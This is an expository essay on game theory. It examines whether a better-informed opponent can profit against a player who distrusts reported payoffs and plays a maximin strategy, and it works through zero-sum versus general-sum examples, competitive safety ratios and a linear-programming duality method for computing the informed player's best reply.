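# Can a better-informed opponent exploit a player who distrusts reported rewards and plays maximin?

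## The game, the information and three meanings of "exploited"

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. The decision-makers are called players, and a number called the payoff, or reward, represents how much a player likes an outcome. In the simplest models every player knows every payoff, but bidders in an auction or parties to a negotiation rarely do. They know roughly what they want, but they rely on announcements, rumours and guesses about what the other side wants, and the other side may have planted some of these.

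A player who distrusts the reported rewards can ignore them and pick the strategy whose worst possible result is as good as possible. Game theorists call this a maximin strategy, or security strategy, and it guarantees the player at least that worst-case result whatever the opponent does. The guarantee is simple mathematics, but whether it amounts to protection is disputed, because an opponent who knows the rewards and can predict that the player will choose maximin may still do very well. Below, the uninformed player lacks, or does not believe, some information about the rewards, and the informed player knows the true rewards of both sides. Papers on the subject often call them the victim and the attacker.

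### Payoffs, strategies and equilibrium

A game between two players with a few actions each can be written as a table called the payoff matrix. One player picks a row and the other picks a column at the same time, and the cell where they meet lists the row player's payoff, then the column player's. The lecture notes *Non-Cooperative Games* begin with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects are questioned separately and each stays silent or testifies. Each gets 2 if both stay silent and 1 if both testify. If only one testifies, that suspect gets 3 and the other gets 0.

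A pure strategy is a choice of one action. A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to actions, and its payoff is the average those probabilities imply. For example, tossing a coin between silence and testimony has a payoff of 2.5 against a silent partner. A best response is a strategy with the highest payoff against a given opposing strategy. Testifying is the best response to both silence (3 instead of 2) and testimony (1 instead of 0), so it is strictly dominant, meaning that it has a higher payoff than any alternative whatever the other player does. A weakly dominant strategy never has a lower payoff than an alternative but may tie with it. *Game Theory* (2015), an open-access textbook, has an example in which each player splits or steals, and splitting is strictly dominant for one player while stealing is only weakly dominant for the other. This distinction determines below whether a game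 has one equilibrium or infinitely many.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both to testify. Other games have several equilibria. In chicken, two drivers head for each other and each either yields or goes straight. Each gets 2 if both yield and 0 if neither does. If only one yields, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. In one equilibrium the first driver yields and the second goes straight, in another they swap roles, and in a third each decides by a fair coin toss.

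In a zero-sum game, such as two-player poker for money, one player's gain is always the other's loss. This need not be true in general-sum games such as chicken and the prisoner's dilemma.

### What maximin guarantees

A maximin strategy is a pure or mixed strategy that maximises the player's lowest expected payoff across everything the opponent could do. This maximum is the player's security value. Only the opponent's pure strategies need checking, because the expected payoff against a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs against pure strategies, so it can't be below the lowest of them.

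The lecture notes *Individual Optimization* work out the maximin strategy for Alice, who must decide whether to carry an umbrella without seeing a forecast. Her payoff from carrying it is 5 in rain and 2 in sun, and her payoff from leaving it at home is 0 in rain and 3 in sun. Always carrying it guarantees her at least 2. Carrying it half the time gives her an average of 2.5 in either weather, and no other mixture guarantees as much. Leyton-Brown and Wright's teaching slides, *Game-Theoretic Analysis*, say a player might choose maximin because it is conservative, or because it is paranoid and believes everyone is out to get it.

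Maximin appeals to a player who distrusts what it hears mainly because it requires little information. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) point out in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* that maximin depends only on a player's own payoffs, while reasoning towards a Nash equilibrium also requires sufficient knowledge of the opponent's.

The security value is a minimum, and a maximin player's actual payoff may be well above it. Hargreaves Heap and Seven construct a game with three actions a side in which the maximin strategy guarantees 5.5 but gives 6.125 when both players use it. A maximin strategy is also not always a good reply to what the opponent is doing. In chicken, the maximin strategy is to yield, which has a security value of 1, but a driver whose opponent also yields would do better by going straight.

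A Nash equilibrium gives each player at least its security value, because a player's equilibrium strategy does at least as well against the opponent's strategy as its maximin strategy would, and the maximin strategy yields at least the security value against any opponent. But this holds only if both players aim at the same equilibrium. Two drivers who each go straight, expecting the other to yield, both get 0. This problem doesn't arise in zero-sum games, where the maximin strategies are the equilibrium strategies, as von Neumann proved in 1928.

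### The running game

The example throughout is a small game in which the uninformed player picks the row, U or D, and the informed player picks the column, L or R.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| **D** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The uninformed player gets 1 for guessing the column correctly, which means playing D against L or U against R. The informed player always does better with L, because R gives it 0. With L, it gets 5 if the uninformed player guesses wrong and 1 if the uninformed player guesses right.

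In the first case, the uninformed player knows all of this and believes it. L is strictly dominant for the informed player, so the uninformed player expects L and answers with D. The pair (D, L) is the only Nash equilibrium and gives each player a payoff of 1. I will call it the honest equilibrium.

Suppose the uninformed player knows only its own payoffs and plays U with probability *p*. Its expected payoff is 1 − *p* against L and *p* against R. The smaller of the two is largest at *p* = 1/2, so the maximin strategy is to choose between U and D with a fair coin toss, and the security value is 1/2. This value is an average, since the player gets either 0 or 1 in a single round. The guarantee holds only if the informed player cannot see the result of the toss before it moves. In this game, the coin toss has an expected payoff of exactly 1/2 against every strategy of the opponent, so a player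 who uses it cannot expect more than the security value either.

If the informed player plays L with probability *q*, its expected payoff is 5*q* against U and *q* against D. The worst case is *q*, so its maximin strategy is to always play L, and its security value is 1. Its payoff in the honest equilibrium is also 1. This makes the game convenient for measurement, because any payoff above 1 comes from something other than honest play between two knowledgeable players.

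The uninformed player's security value of 1/2 is half of what it gets in the honest equilibrium. It gives up the other half to guard against R. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (2012) distinguishes the defensive strategy, with which a player secures its value, from the attack strategy, with which an opponent can hold it to that value. Here the attack strategy is an even mixture of L and R. An informed player has no selfish reason to use it, because it would halve its own payoff in either row compared with playing L. *Application and Value of Deception*, a book chapter on deception in mathematical games, criticizes security strategies in general because they tend to be very conservative, guarding even against actions that would also hurt the opponent. But the uninformed player in the running game can't rule out such actions unless it believes something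 about the informed player's rewards.

The game is Example 4 of *Inception* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2024), except that the informed player gets 1 at (D, L) instead of 0. The original game has many Nash equilibria, although *Inception* describes (D, L) as the only one. When the uninformed player plays D in that game, the informed player gets 0 from either column, so any mix of the columns is a best response. D is a best response to any mix that plays L with probability at least one half, so every such mix forms an equilibrium with D. The uninformed player gets between 1/2 and 1 in these equilibria, depending on the mix.

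Because of the slip, it does not follow that the paper's uninformed player must choose D. That player takes its worst case over all the equilibrium strategies the opponent might be using. With the even mixture among them, D guarantees only 1/2, no more than a coin toss does. This does not affect the lesson that McMahan and colleagues draw from the example, that an informed player can gain by pretending to prefer R. Raising the entry from 0 to 1 makes L strictly dominant instead of weakly dominant and leaves a single equilibrium.

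### Whose rewards are in doubt

"Distrust" can mean that a player doubts reports about the opponent's rewards or reports about its own. The two cases need different treatment.

McMahan and colleagues study doubt about the opponent's rewards. Their uninformed player knows its own reward function for certain, but the reward function it has learned for its opponent may be misinformation that the opponent spread. This doubt doesn't affect the maximin strategy, which depends only on the player's own rewards. In the running game, the calculation used 0, 1, 1 and 0, but not the informed player's 5. If someone tells the uninformed player that the 5 is really 500, or that the informed player strongly prefers R, the maximin strategy is still half and half and the security value is still 1/2.

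Doubt about one's own rewards is another matter, because maximin starts from them. Gould and Vamvoudakis (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Honey-X Deception in Zero-Sum Games*, model a player who sees an altered copy of the payoff matrix while the true matrix goes on determining what it receives. In the running game, suppose that a false reward signal puts the uninformed player's payoff at D/L at 3 when it is really 1. The player now expects 3(1 − *p*) against L and *p* against R, evens them out at *p* = 3/4, and believes that it has secured 3/4. Its true payoff against L is 1/4. It has followed the maximin procedure without a mistake and has ended up with half of its real security value. (Exaggerating the reward for D has also made it play D less often, which is typical of maximin: the better D looks against L, the less of it the player needs to cover that case.)

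The setting determines which of the two doubts is more realistic. McMahan and colleagues argue that an attacker can fake its own preferences more often than it can corrupt the victim's view of the victim's rewards, because people tend to know what they want, while an opponent's preferences are usually private. That seems right for a bidder who knows what a painting is worth to them. It is less obviously right for a network intruder who has to judge from outside which server holds anything valuable, the sort of case Gould and Vamvoudakis have in mind.

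In a zero-sum game, the two doubts are the same. A player who knows that the game is zero-sum can work out the opponent's payoffs from its own, so a lie about one player's payoffs is also a lie about the other's. A player can doubt the opponent's payoffs alone only if the game is general-sum, or if the player is not sure that it is zero-sum.

### Three things "exploited" can mean

Write *u*₁ and *u*₂ for the expected payoffs of the uninformed and the informed player when they play as they do, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ for their security values. To say that the informed player exploits the uninformed one can mean any of the following:

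- (a) the uninformed player falls below its security value: *u*₁ < *v*₁;
- (b) the uninformed player gets less than its best response to this opponent would have brought it;
- (c) the informed player gets more than it could secure without knowing how the uninformed player reasons: *u*₂ > *v*₂.

Research on poker mostly uses meanings (a) and (b). *StratFormer* (2026), on a system that adapts to its opponents in small poker games, measures a strategy's exploitability against the equilibrium value of the game, which in a zero-sum game is the security value, as in (a). The same paper notes that equilibrium play is safe but may leave value unexploited when the opponent plays badly, which is a loss in sense (b). The phrase "safe opponent exploitation" combines both ideas. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, explain it as profiting from an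 opponent's mistakes while still guaranteeing oneself at least the value of the game. Meaning (c) comes from work on deception. McMahan and colleagues observe that an attacker who can predict the victim's reasoning does better than a standard security strategy would allow. They assume that the attacker knows what the victim believes about the attacker, so the informed player's advantage includes more than knowing the rewards.

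Four ways of playing the running game show how the meanings come apart.

| Play | Uninformed gets | Informed gets | (a) | (b) | (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D against L | 1 | 1 | no | no | no |
| U against L | 0 | 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Half U, half D against L | 1/2 | 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Half U, half D against R | 1/2 | 0 | no | yes | no |

In every game, a player who suffers (a) also suffers (b), because the maximin strategy was available and would have brought at least the security value. A player can suffer (b) without suffering (a), as the last two rows show. Calling the last row exploitation is odd, because the informed player has blundered into R and the uninformed player has merely failed to take advantage of the mistake.

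On its own, meaning (c) is a weak criticism of a player. In an equilibrium of chicken where one driver yields and the other goes straight, the driver who goes straight gets 3, which is more than its security value of 1. It gains from being able to predict that the other will yield. The driver who yields gets its security value of 1, and could not have done better against an opponent who goes straight.

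In zero-sum games, senses (a) and (c) are equivalent. By von Neumann's theorem the two players' security values sum to zero, and so do their payoffs, so one player can get more than its security value only if the other gets less. A maximin player who is safe in sense (a) is therefore also safe in sense (c). In general-sum games this equivalence can fail, and much of the disagreement about maximin comes from applying a conclusion about one kind of game to the other. *Application and Value of Deception* calls equilibrium play in zero-sum games safe even if the opponent discovers it. McMahan and colleagues, writing about games that need not be zero-sum, warn that an attacker can still exploit what it knows against a victim who ignores every report and plays maximin. The third row of the table is consistent with both claims, since the uninformed player gets exactly what maximin guaranteed and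 the informed player gets three times what it could have secured.

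## The view that maximin play is safe

In the running game, a player who tosses a coin gets 1/2 on average, while the informed player gets 3. Someone who regards maximin as safe considers only the 1/2. On this view, the player wanted protection from lies and got the payoff it had worked out in advance, so the opponent's winnings don't count against maximin.

### The guarantee

Let *u*₁(*x*, *y*) be the uninformed player's expected payoff when it plays the mixed strategy *x* and the opponent plays *y*. A maximin strategy *x*\* has the highest worst case, and that worst case is the security value *v*₁. No single payoff can lie below the minimum, so for every *y*

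*u*₁(*x*\*, *y*) ≥ min over *y*′ of *u*₁(*x*\*, *y*′) = *v*₁.

The informed player's payoff function *u*₂ doesn't appear in this proof, so no lie about it can weaken the guarantee. The inequality also holds whether the opponent is selfish, spiteful or incompetent. Zhang and Morsky (2024) write in *A maximin based, linear programming approach to worst-case scenario control* that maximin is not generally optimal outside zero-sum games, but can be reasonable when information is incomplete or opponents are irrational or error-prone.

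They find the strategy with a linear program, a standard optimisation problem. The player chooses probabilities that maximise a number *v* while keeping the expected payoff against each of the opponent's actions at or above *v*. Hargreaves Heap and Seven see a practical advantage in this, because computers solve such programs efficiently, while nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding mixed Nash equilibria, even for two players.

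The player needs a complete list of the opponent's possible actions, as well as true information about its own payoffs and a random draw that the opponent can't see. If the list omits an action, the proof doesn't cover it, and the player may get less than *v*₁ when the opponent uses it.

### Why foresight is worth nothing in a zero-sum game

The guarantee limits how much the player can lose. In a zero-sum game, it also limits how much the opponent can gain. Suppose the row player has the payoffs below and the column player loses whatever the row player wins.

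| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2 | 4 |
| **Bottom** | 6 | 0 |

With pure strategies, the most the row player can guarantee is 2, by playing Top. The lowest limit the column player can put on the row player's payoff is 4, by playing Right. Where the payoff falls between 2 and 4 depends on which player predicts the other's move. If the column player foresees Top, it plays Left and the row player gets 2, but if the row player foresees Right, it plays Top and gets 4.

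Randomisation closes the gap. If the row player plays Top with probability *p*, it gets 6 − 4*p* against Left and 4*p* against Right. These are equal at *p* = 3/4, which secures 3. If the column player plays Left with probability *q*, Top earns 4 − 2*q* and Bottom earns 6*q*. These are equal at *q* = 1/2, which holds the row player to 3, so the column player gains nothing more by predicting well.

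The gap closes in every finite two-player zero-sum game. This is von Neumann's minimax theorem:

max over *x* of min over *y* of *u*₁(*x*, *y*) = min over *y* of max over *x* of *u*₁(*x*, *y*).

The left side is what the row player can secure, and the right side is the lowest cap that the column player can impose. The left side can't be larger than the right. Their equality is harder to prove, and in general it holds only with mixed strategies. *Minimax principle*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, describes the same fact as a form of stability, in which neither player profits by leaving its optimal strategy while the other keeps to its own.

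Suppose the column player knows exactly which maximin strategy the row player will use. The row player still gets at least the common value *v*, so the column player gets at most −*v*. But the column player's own optimal strategy already guaranteed it −*v* without this knowledge. Knowing the row player's strategy therefore gives it no advantage, whichever maximin strategy the row player uses.

The row player could even publish its probabilities, as long as it keeps the result of the draw secret. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) compare simultaneous play with Stackelberg games, in which one player commits to a mixed strategy and the other sees it before replying. They note that the two models have the same solutions in finite two-player zero-sum games. Each player can also pick any optimal strategy, because every combination of them is an equilibrium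 with the same payoffs.

Aumann and Maschler (1972), in *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*, write that people generally find the minimax solution satisfactory for zero-sum games in table form, but they have doubts about it for games in extensive form, which the rules describe move by move. Theorists usually convert such a game into a table by listing each player's complete plans. The survey *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* cites Aumann and Maschler for the point that this conversion can lose information about the original game. A published response, *Some Further Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*, describes the matters they raised as long considered settled. The dispute is about whether the minimax plan is sensible to follow. Neither side needs to reject the inequality, which concerns the expected payoff of the whole plan before the first move.

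### Why would anyone play the equilibrium strategy?

Suppose the column player now has its own payoffs, rather than losing whatever the row player wins. The row player's payoffs stay the same.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

In *Competitive Safety Analysis* (2011; conference version 2002), Tennenholtz credits this game to Aumann's *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value* (1985). In its only Nash equilibrium, both players play each action half the time, and each gets 3. The row player's maximin strategy is still to play Top three quarters of the time, and it still secures 3. The equilibrium strategy secures only 2, because it earns the row player 4 against Left but 2 against Right. The same is true of the column player, who can secure 3 by playing Left a quarter of the time.

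So each player gets 3 from the equilibrium strategy if the other cooperates, and 3 from maximin regardless. Hargreaves Heap and Seven quote Aumann as writing that in such circumstances it is "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies". John Harsanyi, who called such games unprofitable, had already argued that rational players should choose maximin in them. Ismail (2014) reports in *Maximin equilibrium* that Aumann and Maschler said in 1972 that they did not know what to recommend but that maximin seemed preferable. They were discussing a different game, but in Ismail's strategically equivalent version of it, the players can again secure exactly their equilibrium payoffs, 3 for the row player and 4 for the column player.

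Aumann's question is harder to answer once we look closely at the equilibrium. When the row player mixes half and half, the column player gets 3 from either Left or Right, so it has no positive reason to mix half and half too. But the row player's payoff of 3 depends on the column player doing so. If the column player happens to prefer Right, the row player gets 2.

The usual answer is that maximin isn't stable. A column player who foresees the row player's maximin strategy gets 4.5 from Left and 2.5 from Right, so it plays Left. A row player who foresees that will switch to Bottom for a payoff of 6, and then the column player will want Right. If both players are advised to use maximin, each has a reason to deviate once it believes the other will comply. Only the half-and-half pair gives neither player a reason to deviate when both know the recommendation.

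This is a good objection to maximin as a prediction of what two clever players will do, but a weaker one to maximin as advice for a player who wants security. A row player who sticks to its maximin strategy gets 3 on average, whatever the column player does or expects, though a single round can still end in 0 or 6. Equilibrium advice can also go wrong when there are several equilibria, as in chicken. Hargreaves Heap and Seven construct a game with two equilibria in which players who choose at random between their equilibrium strategies average 1.75 each, although maximin would have secured them 2 each.

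Ismail has a better objection. He adds one more action, called trick, to each player's options in his version of the 1972 game. A player who chooses trick gets 0. If only the opponent chooses it, the player loses a tiny amount *ε*. The old equilibrium, with payoffs of 3 and 4, is still an equilibrium, because nobody would give up 3 or 4 for 0. But every strategy other than trick now risks a small loss, so the maximin strategy is to play trick, which guarantees 0. A maximin player therefore gives up 3 to avoid losing *ε* to a move that the opponent has no reason to make.

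Ismail's remedy is to take the worst case only over deviations that would benefit the opponent. That works if the player knows the opponent's payoffs, but a distrustful player doubts the reported payoffs. Experiments haven't settled what people do in games where equilibrium play yields no more than maximin guarantees. Hargreaves Heap and Seven report that Morgan and Sefton (2002) found that subjects sometimes favoured maximin and sometimes the equilibrium.

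### When maximin secures the equilibrium payoff

Tennenholtz proves that the match between the two payoffs in Aumann's game follows a more general pattern. In a two-by-two game with no dominated actions and no ties between a player's payoffs against the same opposing action, if the player's maximin strategy is mixed, it secures exactly what the player gets in a Nash equilibrium.

In a completely mixed equilibrium, where both players use all their actions, the column player's mixture gives every row the same expected payoff, *w*. Every strategy of the row player therefore has an expected payoff of *w* against that mixture, including the maximin strategy. If the maximin strategy also gives the same expected payoff against every column, as playing Top with probability three quarters does in Aumann's game, that payoff must be *w*.

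The argument also works in reverse and in larger two-player games. If a strategy secures *w* and earns exactly *w* on average against a mixture of all the columns, it can't earn more than *w* against any of them. In a game with a completely mixed equilibrium, the row player can therefore secure its equilibrium payoff exactly when some mixture of its actions pays the same against every column. *Some interesting properties of maximin strategies* (Pruzhansky, 2011) characterises the two-player games with a completely mixed equilibrium in which the maximin and equilibrium payoffs are equal.

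Tennenholtz also shows how the match can fail:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 100, 100 | 40, 210 |
| **Bottom** | 60, 200 | 50, 90 |

In the equilibrium, the row player plays Top and Bottom equally often, the column player plays Left a fifth of the time, and the row player gets 52. To earn the same amount against both columns, the row player would have to play Top with probability −1/5, which is impossible. Its maximin strategy is Bottom, which secures 50. The loss here is small, but the theory doesn't guarantee a small loss in other games.

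Matching the payoff of "a Nash equilibrium" can also mean matching the worst one. In one of Tennenholtz's examples, two players vote for a leader and both get 0 unless they agree. If agreement on either candidate is worth 1 to each player, the maximin strategy is a coin toss, which secures an expected payoff of 1/2, the same as in the mixed equilibrium. In the game's two other equilibria, both players vote for the same candidate and get 1.

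The same thing happens in his two-player network example. Each player sends a message down one of two lines, and the value of a line halves if both use it. Suppose the fast line is worth 1 to a lone user and the slow line 0.8. Maximin uses the fast line 4/9 of the time, the mixed equilibrium uses it 2/3 of the time, and both yield 2/3. If the players take different lines, the one on the fast line gets 1 and the other gets 0.8.

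### Competitive safety: how much of the equilibrium payoff a player can secure

Where the payoffs don't match, their ratio measures the gap. Tennenholtz calls a strategy *C*-competitive if the player's lowest equilibrium payoff is at most *C* times what the strategy guarantees, in the limit as the number of players grows. A small *C* means the player gives up little by playing safe. In the network games below, the users of a line share its value equally.

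| Setting | *C* | Share of the equilibrium payoff that the player secures |
|---|---|---|
| Two lines, the slow one at least half as fast as the other | 9/8 | 8/9 |
| Two lines of any speeds | 4/3 | 3/4 |
| Many lines, average speed at most *k* times the slowest | *k* | 1/*k* |
| First-price auction with uniform private valuations | *e* | about 0.37 |

The first figure comes from comparing two payoffs. If the fast line is worth *X* and the slow one *αX*, the equilibrium pays each of *n* players about (1 + *α*)*X*/*n*. A cautious player takes the fast line with probability *α*/(1 + *α*) and the slow one otherwise. The others hurt this player most by splitting evenly between the lines, which leaves the player about 4*αX*/((1 + *α*)*n*). The equilibrium payoff is (1 + *α*)²/(4*α*) times as large. This ratio is 9/8 when the slow line is half as fast, and it falls to 1 as the speeds become equal.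 When the slow line has less than a third of the speed, the cautious player does better by always using the fast one, which keeps the ratio from exceeding 4/3.

These bounds depend on the fact that the other users of a network can hurt a player only by crowding its line, and that the worst pattern of crowding isn't very different from what they would do for their own reasons. The running game lacks this feature because its worst case involves a dominated action of the informed player. Its honest equilibrium gives the uninformed player twice the security value. If the uninformed player's payoff at (D, L) were 99 instead of 1, maximin would secure 0.99, compared with an equilibrium payoff of 99. Raising that payoff further can make the ratio as large as one likes.

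In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Tennenholtz assumes *n* bidders whose valuations are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and who never bid above their valuations. A bidder with valuation *v* has an expected equilibrium payoff of *vⁿ*/*n*. In the worst case every rival bids its full valuation, and the bidder's best guarantee comes from bidding (1 − 1/*n*)*v*, which is also its equilibrium bid. The guarantee is a fraction ((*n* − 1)/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹ of the equilibrium payoff. That is a half with two bidders, and it falls towards 1/*e* as bidders join. (The paper prints the exponent as *n*, but its own expressions give *n* − 1.)

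This result offers little reassurance to a suspicious bidder because it assumes the bidder already understands its rivals fairly well. The guarantee is an average over the rivals' valuations, so the bidder has to believe that those valuations are uniform. It also has to believe that nobody will bid above their valuation. Ordinary equilibrium analysis can leave out such bids because they are dominated, but a rival who doesn't mind losing money can make them, and with enough of them the bidder secures nothing.

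### What the guarantee does not promise

The column player in Aumann's game earns 4.5 instead of 3 by foreseeing that the row player will play maximin, and the row player gets 3 either way. The extra 1.5 comes from a better combination of actions. In a zero-sum game, it would have come out of the row player's payoff.

Sometimes both players benefit when the column player foresees the row player's move. In Tennenholtz's game with the payoffs of 50 and 52, a column player who expects Bottom plays Left and gets 200, instead of its equilibrium payoff of 150. The row player gets 60, which is more than its guarantee or its equilibrium payoff.

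The same is true of the three-action game by Hargreaves Heap and Seven. Seven (2026) also posted its payoffs to a decision theory forum, in *Maximin vs Nash*. The equilibrium gives each player 5.75, while maximin guarantees 5.5. An opponent who knows that it faces the maximin strategy does best with its second action, which gives it 7.625 and the maximin player 6.5. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that games in which mutual maximin beats every equilibrium for both players make up more than a negligible share of all games once one player has at least three actions and the other at least two. This cannot happen in two-by-two games.

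Maximin doesn't guarantee any of this, though. It guarantees only a minimum expected payoff, which may be all the player gets. A player may also prefer to accept a lower minimum in exchange for more freedom in choosing a strategy. Zhang and Morsky propose setting a worst-case allowance, the lowest expected payoff that the player is willing to risk. In one of their zero-sum examples, the column player can guarantee an expected payoff of 1/8 only by playing its first action with probability exactly 3/8. If it accepts a minimum of 0, it can choose any probability between 1/3 and 2/5 and use its beliefs about the opponent to pick one.

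Maximin also does nothing to keep the opponent's payoff low. Korzhyk and colleagues describe a defender who can guard one of three targets that an attacker finds equally attractive. The targets differ in value to the defender, so its maximin strategy guards them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. An attacker who knows this strikes the third target and meets a guard only 2/11 of the time. To minimize the attacker's payoff, the defender would have to guard each target a third of the time, which would lower its own worst-case payoff.

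The row player in Aumann's game faces the same choice. It can hold the column player to 3, but only by mixing half and half, which lowers its own guarantee from 3 to 2. To find that mixture, it would also have to know the column player's payoffs, and a player who distrusts reports of those payoffs can't rely on the calculation.

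## The view that an informed opponent profits anyway

A maximin player ignores its opponent's payoffs. An opponent who knows this and knows the player's payoffs can work out what the player will do and choose the most profitable reply. McMahan and colleagues make this point about what they call secure victims, who disregard everything they hear about the attacker's rewards and play maximin. They remark briefly that "the attacker can still exploit its information asymmetry" against such a victim, and that it can compute its best reply in polynomial time, meaning that computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size.

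The method covers a wider class of players. Each has a belief set, the opponent strategies it considers possible, and plays the strategy with the best worst case over that set. A player who is certain what the opponent will do has only one strategy in its belief set, while a maximin player's belief set contains all of the opponent's strategies. Distrust therefore doesn't make a player unpredictable to an opponent who knows how far it goes, because the same calculation works whether the player trusts completely or not at all.

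### Predicting the maximin player

The informed player first has to describe the belief set in a form a computer can handle. McMahan and colleagues use a finite list of base policies, whose mixtures make up the belief set. For a maximin player in a one-step game, the list consists of the informed player's own pure actions, because every mixed strategy is a mixture of those. In the running game, the list contains L and R.

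The informed player then solves the uninformed player's linear program, since it knows the uninformed player's payoffs, which are the only private information in the program. In the running game, the solution is the coin toss, which guarantees 1/2.

From the solution, the informed player learns the security value *v*₁, but may not learn which strategy the uninformed player will use, because several strategies may secure that value. A strategy *x* is a maximin strategy exactly when *u*₁(*x*, *j*) ≥ *v*₁ for every column *j*. These conditions are linear, so the maximin strategies form a polytope *M*, a region with flat sides such as a line segment or a polygon. In the running game, they require U and D to each have probability at least 1/2, so *M* is a single point, the fair coin toss.

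Changing the uninformed player's payoffs produces a game with many maximin strategies:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 5 | 2, 0 |
| **D** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the uninformed player plays U with probability *p*, it now gets 1 against L and 2*p* against R. Any *p* of at least 1/2 guarantees 1, so *M* is the line segment from the coin toss to always playing U. The informed player can't tell which of these strategies it will face.

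A maximin player already considers every strategy possible, and the list of pure actions only records this so that the informed player can reproduce that player's reasoning. The informed player does not use the list to propose policies for the victim to respond to, though a reader might think so because most of the paper is about an attacker who spreads fake rewards to change what the victim believes.

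The difference shows up if the informed player enters the wrong list, which changes the program's forecast but not the uninformed player's behaviour. If the informed player enters R alone, the program finds that the uninformed player's best response is U and predicts that the informed player will get 5 by playing L. If it enters L alone, the program predicts D and a payoff of 1. In both cases the informed player gets 3, because the uninformed player hasn't seen the list and still tosses its coin.

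### The best reply and the duality step

When *M* is a single point, the rest is easy. In the running game, L earns the informed player an average of 3 against a coin toss and R earns 0, so the informed player plays L.

When *M* contains many strategies, the informed player needs some way to deal with its own uncertainty. In the game with the line segment, L earns it 1 + 4*p*, which may be anything from 3 to 5. McMahan and colleagues assume that the informed player is cautious too, and that it maximises its payoff against whichever maximin strategy suits it least:

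max over *y* of min over *x* in *M* of *u*₂(*x*, *y*).

This gives 3 in the game with the line segment, although the informed player may get more by luck. A bolder informed player could instead guess how the uninformed player chooses among its maximin strategies, but the theorems don't cover that.

The expression isn't a linear program as it stands, because it combines a maximum with a minimum and the expected payoff multiplies the unknown probabilities in *x* by those in *y*. Duality lets us rewrite it as one. In *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, von Stengel (2022) explains that linear programs come in pairs, one a maximisation and the other a minimisation. Any solution that meets the conditions of one program sets a bound on the value of the other (weak duality). If both programs have such solutions, their optimal values are equal (strong duality).

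Suppose for a moment that *y* is fixed. Finding the maximin strategy that gives the informed player the least is then a minimisation with only *x* unknown, so it has a dual, which is a maximisation. The informed player can carry out this maximisation and the choice of *y* together, as one linear program. The dual has a weight *w*ⱼ ≥ 0 for each column *j* and one further number *a*, which may be negative. The informed player chooses *y*, the weights and *a* to maximise

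*v*₁ × (sum of the *w*ⱼ) − *a*

subject to one condition for every row *i*:

*u*₂(*i*, *y*) + *a* ≥ sum over *j* of *w*ⱼ *u*₁(*i*, *j*).

The program looks obscure, but a short argument shows that any solution comes with a guarantee for the informed player. Take any maximin strategy *x* and average the row conditions using its probabilities:

*u*₂(*x*, *y*) + *a* ≥ sum over *j* of *w*ⱼ *u*₁(*x*, *j*) ≥ *v*₁ × (sum of the *w*ⱼ).

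The second inequality holds because a maximin strategy earns the uninformed player at least *v*₁ against every column. Subtracting *a* shows that the informed player gets at least the amount the program maximises, whichever maximin strategy the uninformed player uses. The best such guarantee is exact by strong duality, so the program doesn't understate what the informed player can count on.

In the running game, *v*₁ is 1/2. Write *q* for the probability of L. The program maximises (*w*_L + *w*_R)/2 − *a* subject to

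5*q* + *a* ≥ *w*_R (from row U),

*q* + *a* ≥ *w*_L (from row D).

Adding the two conditions and halving gives 3*q* + *a* ≥ (*w*_L + *w*_R)/2, so the amount to maximise is at most 3*q*, and hence at most 3. The program reaches 3 with *q* = 1, *w*_L = 0, *w*_R = 4 and *a* = −1, so the informed player always plays L.

The weight of 4 on R measures how much the informed player gains from the uninformed player's fear of R. If the uninformed player accepted a guarantee against R that was 0.01 lower, it could play U with probability 0.49 instead of 0.5, and the informed player's payoff from L could fall by 0.04. The weight on L is zero because relaxing the guarantee against L wouldn't let the uninformed player reduce the informed player's payoff any further.

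The informed player profits because the uninformed player chooses U half the time, only to protect itself against R. The informed player doesn't want to play R, but it gets 5 instead of 1 whenever its opponent chooses U.

Von Stengel shows that the dual of the uninformed player's own program gives the opponent's strategy that holds that player to its security value. A selfish informed player has no reason to use this attack strategy in the running game. The second program instead computes the reply that is best for the informed player.

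### Games with several steps

McMahan and colleagues extend the method to Markov games with a fixed number of steps. For example, in a two-step version of the running game, the players play once, then play a second time if the uninformed player chose U. Otherwise the game ends after the first step. Each player wants to maximise its expected total.

A pure policy for the informed player now specifies an action for each of the two steps, so there are four: L then L, L then R, R then L, and R then R. A player with *m* actions, *S* states and *H* steps has *m* to the power *S* × *H* pure policies. With two actions, ten states and ten steps, there are about 10³⁰, too many to list.

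The informed player needs a much shorter list, with one constant policy per action. In the two-step game these are "always L" and "always R". They suffice because McMahan and colleagues let the mixture of base policies vary by state and step. To play L then R, for example, the player puts all the weight on "always L" at the first step and all of it on "always R" at the second. The player can build any other policy the same way, because a policy is just a mixture of actions at each state and step.

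The list would be too short if the opponent had to draw one base policy at the start and follow it to the end. An uninformed player who assumed this could play U first and D second. The player would guess right on the second step against "always L" and on the first step against "always R", for a total of 1 either way. This is more than any strategy guarantees in the real two-step game. An opponent who played L then R would hold that player to 0.

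The informed player works backwards from the last step, where each state is an ordinary table game. For each state, it solves two linear programs and records one value for each player. It then moves back a step, adds the expected value of the next state to every cell, and solves the two programs for the updated table, repeating this until it reaches the first step. With *S* states and *H* steps, this takes 2 × *S* × *H* linear programs.

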